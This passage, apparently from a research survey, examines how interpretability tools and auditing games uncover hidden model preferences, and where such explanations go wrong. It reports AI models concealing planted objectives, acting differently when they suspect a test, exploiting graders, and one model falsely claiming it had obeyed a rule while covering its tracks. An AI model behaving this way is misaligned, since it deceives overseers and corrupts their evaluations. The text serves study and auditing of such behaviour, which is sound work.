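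The words at the top of the list often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2, the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and then "seven". The lens can also show a conflict with a preference: when the researchers began Claude's answer for it with text that went against its preferences, "BUT" appeared. This suggests an objection, but a researcher still has to work out what the objection is.

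The lens is a fixed linear calculation, so it can't generate a made-up explanation as a verbaliser can. But it covers only single tokens, and an attitude such as "willing to accept more risk for a higher return" has no single token. Its output is also mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

Later versions address the noise. The R-lens changes how the calculation traces effects backwards through the model. The J++ lens, which Anthropic described in October 2026, also sorts activations into clusters and largely ignores those that give poor results. In Anthropic's tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better than either earlier lens.

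Experiments with the lens also suggest that a small part of a model's activation largely determines what it reports about itself. The researchers took Claude's internal vectors for various concepts and split each into a part made up of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. They then asked Claude to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and tried to replace its choice with another by changing one of the two parts. Changing the lens part brought the new item into Claude's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

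Information outside that part can still affect what the model does. Claude continued a past-tense passage in the right tense, but "past" didn't appear in the lens until the researchers asked when the events took place. A model's attitude to risk could likewise shape every choice it makes between portfolios without appearing in the part that the model can report.

If so, training on accurate reports might work by making decision weights available to that part. Outsiders can't test this on GPT-4o, because the lens requires access to the model's weights. But they could repeat Plunkett and colleagues' experiment on an open model and check whether words for the most important attributes become more prominent in the lens after training.

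## Can inspection uncover a preference the model does not disclose?

A model may fail to report a preference because it can't, or because it was trained to deny it. If auditors question such a model and find nothing, they can't tell whether there was anything to find. Researchers therefore test their methods on preferences they planted themselves. They train a model to pursue an aim and conceal it, then ask auditors, who may be people or AI agents, to identify the aim. The researchers in this auditing game know the right answer, so they can count how often each method leads to it.

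### A model trained to please reward models

Much of the later work builds on a game that Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues set up in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The game used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even where reward models are wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, describe how it acquired this objective. The first stage of training included documents about an invented Oxford University paper listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as favouring recipes with chocolate, but others are harmful, such as a reluctance to recommend seeing a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to identify the objective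 that connects these behaviours, not just individual biases.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people tried to find a model's objective without being told what it was, and three succeeded.

In later rounds, AI agents replaced the teams. They could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, but failed with one trained on text that left out the Oxford documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the first SAE may have served mainly as an elaborate way to search the training data. Anthropic likewise says that the earlier tools worked by helping auditors trace odd behaviour to the data that caused it. Tracing behaviour to data is less useful than reading a preference from the activations, because a real preference may come from extremely rare data or from no particular data at all.

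### Winning without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replayed the game with an NLA. They trained the NLA, and an SAE for comparison, on general text without the Oxford documents. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found the objective in 12% to 15% of audits when it had an NLA but no access to the training data, according to Anthropic. Without an NLA, it succeeded in less than 3% of audits, even with other interpretability tools.

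In a typical successful run, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the answer, and found explanations describing the behaviour as an example of "known reward model biases". The SAE had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that linked them.

The win rate is low, and it depended on knowing which layer to inspect. The researchers used a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. Text from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor of an ordinary model wouldn't have that earlier work to guide them. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that the agents found, so it mainly helped them explain habits they had already noticed.

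The explanations may not have come from the activations, either. Because the verbaliser started as a copy of the target, its weights already held what the target had learned from the Oxford documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that NLA training drew out this latent knowledge. If so, the verbaliser might mention reward models even when it receives an activation that encodes only chocolate. Running it on activations from an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku would help to test this. Where the explanations came from doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to win, but it does matter to anyone claiming that the motive was active while the model chose its ingredients.

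When the agent could search the pretraining documents, it hardly needed the NLA, because it often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents that could also search the post-training data did worse because they expected the problem to be there and spent most of their time searching that data.

### Planted preferences may be easier to find

A planted preference may stand out more than one that developed over the whole of training, because narrow fine-tuning leaves clear traces. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one model to give hints about a secret word but never say it. In an early draft of the study, white-box tools were very good at finding the word. The researchers then realised that training on so little else had biased the model's activations towards its secret. After they mixed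 in at least ten times as much unrelated chat, no method worked well on this model when the auditor asked it for the word.

A planted preference also has a short description, because somebody wrote one before training began. A preference that emerged from thousands of separate judgements may not have one. But planted preferences could be harder to find in one respect, because researchers train the model to hide them, whereas an unplanned preference may be visible to anyone who offers the model the right choice. *Would this change your answer?* concludes that it is unclear whether success in these games carries over to behaviour that arose naturally.

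### Three secrets

Cywiński and colleagues compared white-box and black-box methods for uncovering three kinds of secret. Two black-box methods worked best. In one, called prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's answer ("My secret is:") and the model finishes it. In the other, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. The rationale is that the model learned to keep the secret as the assistant and may not keep it when writing as the user.

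| Planted secret | White-box tools, when the auditor asks directly | Prefilling or writing as the user |
|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold" | Largely ineffective | Largely ineffective, though better when the auditor asks for the word in another language |
| An encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish | Better than reading the answer alone | Over 90% success |
| The user's gender | Better than reading the answer alone | Over 90% success |

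The white-box tools included the logit lens and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Cywiński and colleagues think these did less well because a model can refuse a question without using its secret. If it declines to say whether the user is a woman, the user's gender may never appear in its activations. With ordinary questions, where the secret shaped the answer, the same tools improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. Readings from the original model, before it learned the secret, mostly did not help, so the tools were detecting something the training had added.

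Asking a model "do you favour one country over another?" and inspecting the refusal is probably the wrong way to look for a hidden preference. Giving it a decision that the preference would affect, and inspecting its activations while it decides, should work better.

The auditors in this study were small language models that judged one transcript at a time. They were also told what kind of secret to look for, which made the task much easier than a real audit.

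### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues removed that advantage. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 (70B) to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, several of which are preferences, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or opposing the regulation of AI. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, which gave 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

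With ordinary chat alone, the agent won 35.5% of the time. Black-box tools made little difference until a second language model generated many varied prompts for them. With those prompts, the agent won 51.6% of the time using prefilling, 53.2% by having the model write as the user, and 58.0% by having the model continue plain text outside the chat format.

White-box tools helped mainly with models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. For these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the agent did between 3 and 4 percentage points worse with white-box tools than with chat alone. Steering the models towards honesty had the lowest success rate, 22.3% overall, and steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which the agent wasted time investigating.

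How much white-box tools help varies by behaviour. Among the models most open to inspection, the agent with only chat detected opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 investigations. An SAE showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16. Activation oracles raised this to 14, but prefilling with help raised it to 15. No white-box tool helped the agent detect the other behaviour, giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the models wrote as users, however, those users said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent identified the behaviour from this in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations.

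The comparison may somewhat understate what inspection can reveal. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle took their readings from 50 generic prompts, and a preference about legislation may not be active when the model answers a generic question. The agent also missed clues that the tools provided. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE revealed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the study appeared, so a stronger auditor might learn more from the same readings.

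### When asking would have worked anyway

When a white-box tool succeeds, a few good questions might have revealed the same thing, so the success doesn't show that inspection was necessary. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed the experiment in *Pando* to distinguish cases where inspection is necessary from cases where questions are enough. They trained 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed attributes. A third of the models learned to explain their true rule, a third learned to explain a false one based on other attributes, and a third learned no explanation.

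The auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, and had to predict further decisions. Let $D$ be those ten decisions, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision on it. Zhong and colleagues prove that adding $W$ can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

$I$ measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision to someone who already has all the other information. If the explanation reveals the whole rule, $I$ is zero and even a perfect tool adds no information about the decision.

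| What the auditor had besides the ten decisions | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Attribution graph | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when it explained itself truthfully. When it didn't, only RelP and a simpler related method helped. Both use gradients to estimate how small changes in each part of the input would affect the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no".

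Zhong and colleagues also examined why the other tools failed. They scored each attribute from each tool's output and tested what the scores depended on. Whether the attribute was part of the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in RelP's scores but only 2% of the variation in the logit lens's scores, where 47% depended on which attribute it was. The logit lens was mostly detecting that the model had read about an attribute, such as the car's colour, and not whether that attribute affected the decision. This test measured the difference between a descriptive signal and an evaluative one in a case where the right answer was known.

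Even RelP's advantage was small, and the rules were far simpler than most real preferences. With four attributes in the rule, every method scored between 57% and 61%, not far above guessing. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 improved auditors, and the best beat RelP by only one or two percentage points.

How much inspection helps can also depend on the preference. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent looked for biases planted in models that made clinical decisions. All three white-box tools helped the agent uncover biases about race, but steering made it less successful at uncovering biases about age. The study also found a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model voiced its bias and how often black-box auditing succeeded. Black-box methods may therefore do well in these auditing games partly because the models conceal their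 biases poorly. Inspection would be needed more if a model concealed its preferences better, but nobody has shown that current tools could uncover them.

### Models that suspect a test

With an ordinary model, auditors have no known answer to check their findings against, but Anthropic has still used inspection to audit models before releasing them. One of its main concerns is that a model may behave well in a safety test because it recognises the test, so its choices there may not reflect what it would choose elsewhere.

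One test examines whether Claude will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to and never mentioned a test, but an NLA explanation included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took explanations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the model as aware of being tested if any of them referred to a test. By this measure, Opus 4.6 was aware in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, although it never said so. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations. In a sample of 50 real coding sessions, the method flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing tests.

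The researchers could not directly observe whether Claude suspected it was being tested, so they changed things that should affect that suspicion. They rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, which lowered the readings or left them unchanged. They also steered the model with a vector for being tested, and the readings rose or fell with the direction of steering.

These checks support the method, but each allows another explanation. A verbaliser might recognise text that looks like a test even if Claude had not drawn that conclusion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this less likely because the verbaliser receives only one activation at a time. In the steering check, the verbaliser may have detected only the vector that the researchers added. The method also misses cases. In the blackmail test, it found less suspicion than Claude openly expressed, apparently because it sampled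 only 50 tokens from a response of thousands. The researchers therefore recommend using the readings to compare one test with another, not to estimate how strongly Claude suspects a test.

### Reasoning about the grader

Inspection has also revealed unspoken reasoning about grading. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros (stored sequences of commands) in a task. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. The NLA explanations described the line as a way to mislead a presumed grader, but none of this appeared in what the model wrote.

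*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of the system card (a developer's report on a new model), describes a similar case. An early version of Mythos Preview came across the answer to its task in a database where it wasn't supposed to look. It submitted the answer but widened the margin of error to make the result look less suspicious. SAE features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active, and an NLA explanation mentioned "maintaining plausible deniability". The final version did not show this behaviour in testing. Anthropic was fairly confident that the model was trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means rather than pursuing a hidden goal.

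Two methods agreed here, which is better than relying on an NLA alone. But both use the same activations, and the actions were already suspicious without inspection. Inspection added evidence about the purpose of those actions, which matters for preferences because a careless mistake and a cover-up can look alike when judged by actions alone.

Later models show the same pattern. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its activations indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. According to the marketing firm Digital Applied (2026), the card also reports that in coding environments where cheating the grader was a particular risk, about 24% of training episodes contained hidden awareness of grading, and in 6% the model actively exploited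 it. The firm says this affected how the model presented its work, not the code itself.

### Does the suspicion change what a model does?

For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic tried to count only the cases in which the model's suspicion that it was being evaluated affected its behavior. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the tools' readings connected the suspicion to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

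The blog post criticises Anthropic for saying almost nothing about the direction or size of the suspicion's effect on those choices. This is a serious gap, because the 43% figure could mean that the model was slightly more careful in many tests or that it hid harmful behaviour in some of them.

Two experiments on related models suggest that recognising a test can have a large effect on a model's behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed Mythos Preview's internal representations of being tested, the model became more deceptive, and the increase was larger than in its recent predecessors. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment that needed no access to the model's internals. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task that it could complete by cheating, but in 7% when one added line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent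 behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The post calls these results tentative, and they concern a single task.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and take a real situation for a test. In 2026 Anthropic assessed incidents in which it had told Claude that a cybersecurity exercise was a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected the exercise to the open internet. Claude's actions reveal little about its willingness to attack real systems if it believed what it was told, but a great deal if it realised the truth and carried on. Anthropic has engaged METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff. Transcripts can show what Claude did, but they show what it believed only if it wrote its beliefs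 down honestly.

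## How can an explanation of a model's internals be wrong?

Researchers who look inside a model don't have to rely on what it writes, but what they find can also mislead them. A probe can detect information that the model never uses, and steering can change a choice by disrupting the model. Some methods find convincing patterns even in networks with random weights. Even when an explanation fits the evidence, a quite different one may fit just as well, or both may leave out something important.

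### Information the model has but doesn't use

If an investor's prompt includes the line "risk tolerance: 0.9", a probe could read the number from the activations almost perfectly, even if the number had no effect on which portfolio the model picked.

Two equally accurate probes can therefore have very different links to behaviour. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, found such a pair in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion weights. Yap assembled pairs of prompts for each of five traits, one prompt designed to bring the trait out and the other to suppress it. A linear probe learned to tell the two kinds apart from the features of an SAE. Yap then turned the probe's weights into a steering vector by adding up the features' directions in those proportions:

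$$v=W_{\text{dec}}\,w_{\text{probe}}$$

The probes for eagerness to use tools and for willingness to take risks came from the same SAE at the same layer. Each probe explained about 79% of the variation on new prompts, and their steering vectors were similar in length and almost at right angles.

Yap tested the vectors on 50 tasks in which the model could run code, search the web, handle files or ask the user a question. Without steering, the model made 1.34 tool calls per task, and 78% of them were questions to the user. With the tool-use vector at its best strength, it made 4.26 calls per task, and 88% of them were web searches. The risk vector mostly made the model do less. It asked fewer questions without making other tool calls instead, and it called no tool in 70% of tasks, compared with 38% without steering. Yap concludes that the risk direction is a real pattern that accompanies bold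 or cautious behaviour without causing it.

That conclusion is a little too strong. A vector that stops a model from asking questions does have an effect, and one of Yap's tables shows it slightly raising the share of actions that Yap counted as risky. The tool-use vector worked only at a very large size, which Yap puts at 12.8 times the root-mean-square norm of the residual stream, so its success may also be hard to interpret. The probes also learned to classify prompts rather than actions, so the risk probe may just have detected wording that called for boldness. The experiment still shows that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its direction will steer the model.

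The standard remedy is a causal test, in which researchers change the information and see whether the behaviour changes too. If they delete the information and the behaviour stays the same, as happened with Gemma's preference vector, that doesn't prove the model doesn't use it. Several pathways may each be enough to produce the behaviour, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls overdetermination. Researchers can also steer the model, but successful steering has its own problems as evidence.

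### Steering that works for the wrong reason

When steering along a direction changes a model's choices, researchers have found what *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls a "control handle". This doesn't show that the model uses the same direction when nobody is steering it. To show that, researchers need further evidence, for example that steering along the direction has the same effect in new contexts and works only through a specific part of the activations.

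The gap arises partly because each layer is trained on the activations that earlier layers produce, which occupy a small part of the space of possible vectors. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes how steering may move the activations outside that part, so that later layers receive vectors unlike any in training and the output can become incoherent. The steering has to be strong enough to overcome the model's existing tendency but weak enough to avoid this, and the right strength may differ from one prompt to the next.

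An experimenter who measures only one thing can easily miss incoherence. At strength 2, Yap's vector for autonomy cut questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10, as one would expect of a more independent agent. At strength 5, the model stopped calling tools altogether, so it asked no questions. Someone who counted only questions would have recorded this as perfect autonomy. A forced choice between A and B could hide the same failure, because even a badly disrupted model may print one of the two letters.

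Researchers have proposed several controls. The simplest is to add a random vector of the same length, as Gilg and colleagues did, which shows whether any push of that size would have worked. A stricter control limits the size of the push to a change that occurs naturally. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) applies it to vectors that make a model carry out a task, such as one it would normally infer from examples in the prompt. If $h_c$ is the activation on a correct prompt and $h_s$ the activation on a version with the prompt shuffled, the rescaled vector is

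$$v'=\lVert h_c-h_s\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

A vector that works only at several times this size probably produces an effect that doesn't occur in the model's normal operation. A similar test for a preference would measure the difference between activations on a task the model tends to choose and on one it tends to avoid, and would keep the vector no larger than that difference.

The direction of a change to an activation matters as well as its size. If natural activations lie along a curve, a straight line between two of them passes through regions where no natural activation lies, just as a straight tunnel between two cities leaves the surface of the Earth. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) therefore fits the curved surface first and moves the activation along it. This requires examples that cover the surface,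 which are easier to find for a concept with an obvious order than for something like a preference for certain kinds of office work.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of how models produce the confidence they state in their answers, combined several of these checks on Gemma 3. The interventions changed the length of the activations by at most 10% and kept their direction nearly the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means an identical direction. But even activations from different trials usually had a similarity of at least 0.997, so a similarity just above 0.99 could still be a large change by comparison. A better check compared two neighbouring tokens. The same interventions disturbed the activations about equally at both tokens but had the expected effect on stated confidence at only one, which general disruption would not explain. Five techniques,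 including steering, patching and blocking attention, also pointed to that token.

### Labels that don't match a feature's effect

People usually label a feature based on the text that activates it, so the feature can also steer a model reliably without having the effect its label suggests.

It is hard to say how often a feature's label fails to match its effect, but the two seem only loosely related. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models with 2 to 9 billion weights. They scored each SAE on how well a language model could describe its features, and separately on how well those features steered the model being studied towards the concepts described without spoiling its answers. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.298, which means that if two of the SAEs were picked at random, the one with the clearer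 features would also be better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Many features barely affect the output, so Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with only the features that changed the model's next-token probabilities most. Choosing features this way improved steering scores by about 52% over the best earlier method, but the link between steering scores and clear descriptions disappeared. This weakens the assumption that a feature with a clear label is a good candidate for the cause of a behaviour, although comparisons between whole SAEs don't show how often an individual label is wrong.

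Anthropic found that features that seem to represent the same motive can affect behaviour differently. In the blackmail test, Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the setup as a test and refuses. Researchers collected several features that seemed to concern desperation, judging by the text that activated them and the words they promoted. Strengthening one of them made the model commit blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect. The effective feature fed into later features about acting on desperation, while the others fed into features about discussing it, which may explain the difference. An auditor who relied on the features' labels might have watched the wrong one, or concluded from its activity that a model was desperate when it was only reading about desperation.

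One remedy is to look at a feature's later connections, though this gave only a modest improvement when Anthropic had Claude pick the influential feature from groups of lookalikes. Another is to label features by their effect on the output instead of the text that activates them. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) argues that one steering run is not enough for this, because it shows the effect under a single set of conditions, and a second run can reveal a different but equally coherent effect of the same direction. For example, a feature that made a model choose the safer portfolio might make it write in a formal tone in another setting, so the label "risk aversion" would describe only one of its effects.

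### Structure found in noise

In 2009, as a demonstration, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotions. A scan contains so many spots that some will match any pattern by chance, and the analysis hadn't corrected for this.

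*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes similar results from networks that have learned nothing. In one experiment, the researchers trained linear probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using BERT, an early language model, and 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but the trained model's results were not statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies on any layer.

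This happens because random layers scramble the input without erasing it. If "dreadful" always produces one kind of vector and "marvelous" another, a probe can learn from the labels which vectors go with bad reviews. The probe, not the network, has then learned to evaluate the film. A probe for preferences could do the same, since an untrained network would also produce different vectors for a maths problem and a scam email. So it matters that Gilg and colleagues' probes did better on the models' activations than on a text encoder's output.

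The remedy is to run the whole analysis again on networks that can't contain the mechanism. If $B$ random networks each give a score, and $k$ of them score at least as high as the real one, the probability of such a result by chance is at most about

$$p=\frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

With 20 random networks and $k=0$, the p-value is 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The test is practical even for large models, because researchers don't have to retrain anything. Real findings can pass it. Probes for parts of speech do better on BERT's middle layers than on the random versions, and probes for the locations of places do clearly better on the last layers of a small model called Pythia-160M. A probe that fails the test provides no evidence that the trained layers added anything, but the information may still be present, since much of it may already be in the vectors for individual words.

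SAEs have a similar problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs find apparently meaningful features even in transformers with random weights. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained model, Gemma-2-2B, but restricted the SAE, starting each feature at a random direction and letting training move it only slightly. The restricted SAE scored about the same as a normal one on how well a language model could describe its features (0.87 against 0.90) and on how well researchers could use it to edit one fact without changing others (0.73 against 0.72).

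"Slightly" here means that each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. That still allows a learned part with 60% of the direction's length, which is a lot of freedom in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the score for editing facts fell to about 0.6, and in a related SAE design the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. So training does improve an SAE, but the usual scores are poor at showing how much. They present their results as a criticism of those scores, not of SAEs in general.

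An SAE can learn different features when it is retrained on the same data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 (8B), shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but does not give a complete list of the features a model uses. A researcher who finds a feature for "prefers safe investments" should check whether it appears again after retraining. If it does, it is not an accident of the starting weights, but only a causal test can show whether the model uses it.

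### Several explanations that fit equally well

Careful statistics can't help if two different explanations make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through the smallest possible case, which is easy to restate as a preference. Suppose a model has to reject risky portfolios. Its input $X$ is 1 if a portfolio is risky and 0 if it is safe. Two internal parts, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the model rejects the portfolio if either of them is 1:

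$$A=X,\qquad B=X,\qquad Y=A\ \text{or}\ B$$

A researcher who switches off $B$ finds that the model still works perfectly and concludes that $A$ makes the decision. Another researcher switches off $A$, gets the same result, and concludes that $B$ does. More data won't show who is right, because both explanations correctly predict the model's decision for every possible portfolio. Choosing the simpler explanation won't help either, because the two are equally simple. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable, meaning that the evidence fits more than one answer.

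The way out is to ask the model something new. If the researcher shows it a safe portfolio and forces $A$ to 1, the explanations no longer agree:

| Test | Model's answer | "Only A matters" | "Only B matters" | "Both matter" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky portfolio | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Safe portfolio | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Safe portfolio, A forced to 1 | Reject | Reject | Accept | Reject |
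| Safe portfolio, B forced to 1 | Reject | Accept | Reject | Reject |

Only the last explanation matches every row. The researcher knew which parts to force in this example, but in a large model, finding the tests that distinguish between the explanations is the hard part.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit a small trained network. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and was trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". The researchers enumerated every circuit, meaning every subset of the network's neurons and connections that could carry the calculation.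 They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each could be interpreted as logical steps in about 536 ways, all consistent with its activations.

The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. The number fell when a network learned several logical functions at once, at least up to four, presumably because it had less spare capacity. Language models learn a great many tasks, so this may reduce the number of explanations for them too. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

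Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can test whether separate groups of neurons could each produce the same answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that such alternatives are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. If that carries over to preferences, explanations of strong preferences will be more trustworthy than explanations of close calls, which are often the decisions people most want explained.

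A researcher can also propose an algorithm first, such as "estimate the risk, then compare it with a limit", and then look for it inside the model. To find the activations that supposedly hold the risk estimate, the researcher trains an alignment map, a function that translates between the model's activations and the algorithm's variables. The researcher then copies those activations from one prompt to another and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of outputs that match the predictions is the interchange accuracy.

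Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is uninformative if the map can be any function. Under fairly mild assumptions, such a map can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. One assumption is that a layer's activations preserve everything about the input. A complicated enough map can then compute the algorithm's variables itself, so the model needn't implement the algorithm.

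Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm first works out the order of the names and then picks the person who isn't giving. When they used a flexible map between the algorithm and a model's internals, the algorithm matched language models with random weights at 100% interchange accuracy, although those models couldn't do the task. When they restricted the map to linear functions, only the trained model came close to a perfect match.

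Restricting the map works only if models encode their variables linearly, and researchers disagree about how safe that assumption is. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence that some concepts are not linear. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) replies, in effect, that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model in which a variable that causes behaviour takes a non-linear form. Both can be true, since a model might encode a concept non-linearly and never use that encoding. The dispute matters for preferences because linear probes, steering vectors and SAE features all rely on the assumption of linearity. If they agree about a preference, that is good evidence that the result is not an accident of one method, but it does not rule out an error they share.

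### What an explanation leaves out

An explanation can be true and still leave out most of what happens inside the model. Researchers who patch activations tend to assume that the parts they have identified account for every route by which the input affects the output. *Position* (2026) examines published claims about cause and effect inside models and finds that researchers often leave this assumption unstated. In one well-known study, researchers traced how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences like the one about the mango. They patched ten attention heads but didn't say whether other routes existed. The assumption may be false even when researchers state it, but readers then know what to check.

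For SAEs, the usual measure of completeness is the share of variance explained, which can be high even when an SAE misses most of the features. Korznikov and colleagues showed this with synthetic data whose features they knew. They created 3,200 features, made some far more common than others, and added about 20 of them together to form each data point. Four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common. SAEs miss rare features because training minimises the average error, and a feature that is active once in 100,000 tokens contributes almost nothing to that average.

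The invented data had only 100 dimensions for its features, which may make them harder to separate than features in a real model with thousands of dimensions. Still, preferences seem especially prone to this kind of failure. The text used to train an SAE may very rarely involve a choice between two surgical treatments, so the SAE could easily miss a feature that matters only for such choices. A preference can also have large effects while accounting for very little of the variance, as it did in Gemma.

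A search that finds no preference is therefore weak evidence that there is none. How weak depends on how often the search would succeed if there were one. Suppose the chance that a model has a certain hidden preference is $q$ before the search, and the search finds such preferences with probability $d$ and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that the preference exists is

$$\frac{q(1-d)}{q(1-d)+(1-q)}$$

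With white-box tools, Sheshadri and colleagues' auditing agent identified the planted behaviour in 46.9% of investigations of the models on which those tools helped most. If there is a 50% chance that a model has the behaviour, a search with that success rate ($d=0.469$) that finds nothing lowers the chance only to 35%. If the search succeeded 90% of the time, finding nothing would lower the chance to 9%.

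The remedy is to measure $d$ before trusting a negative result, by planting preferences of the kind in question and counting how many the method finds. This estimate may not hold for preferences that arose in ordinary training. It would also be too high if a developer had trained the model against the internal signals the method relies on, because the model could have learned to keep the preference without producing those signals.

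Researchers can also test an explanation on new situations, which doesn't require planted examples. If the explanation is that a model rejects portfolios above a certain risk, it should also predict what the model does with loans, with much larger sums, or under another persona. A failed prediction shows that the explanation is missing something, but not what. Successful predictions make the explanation more useful for similar cases, but they can't rule out a preference that would appear only in an untested situation.

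## Does a model have stable preferences to find?

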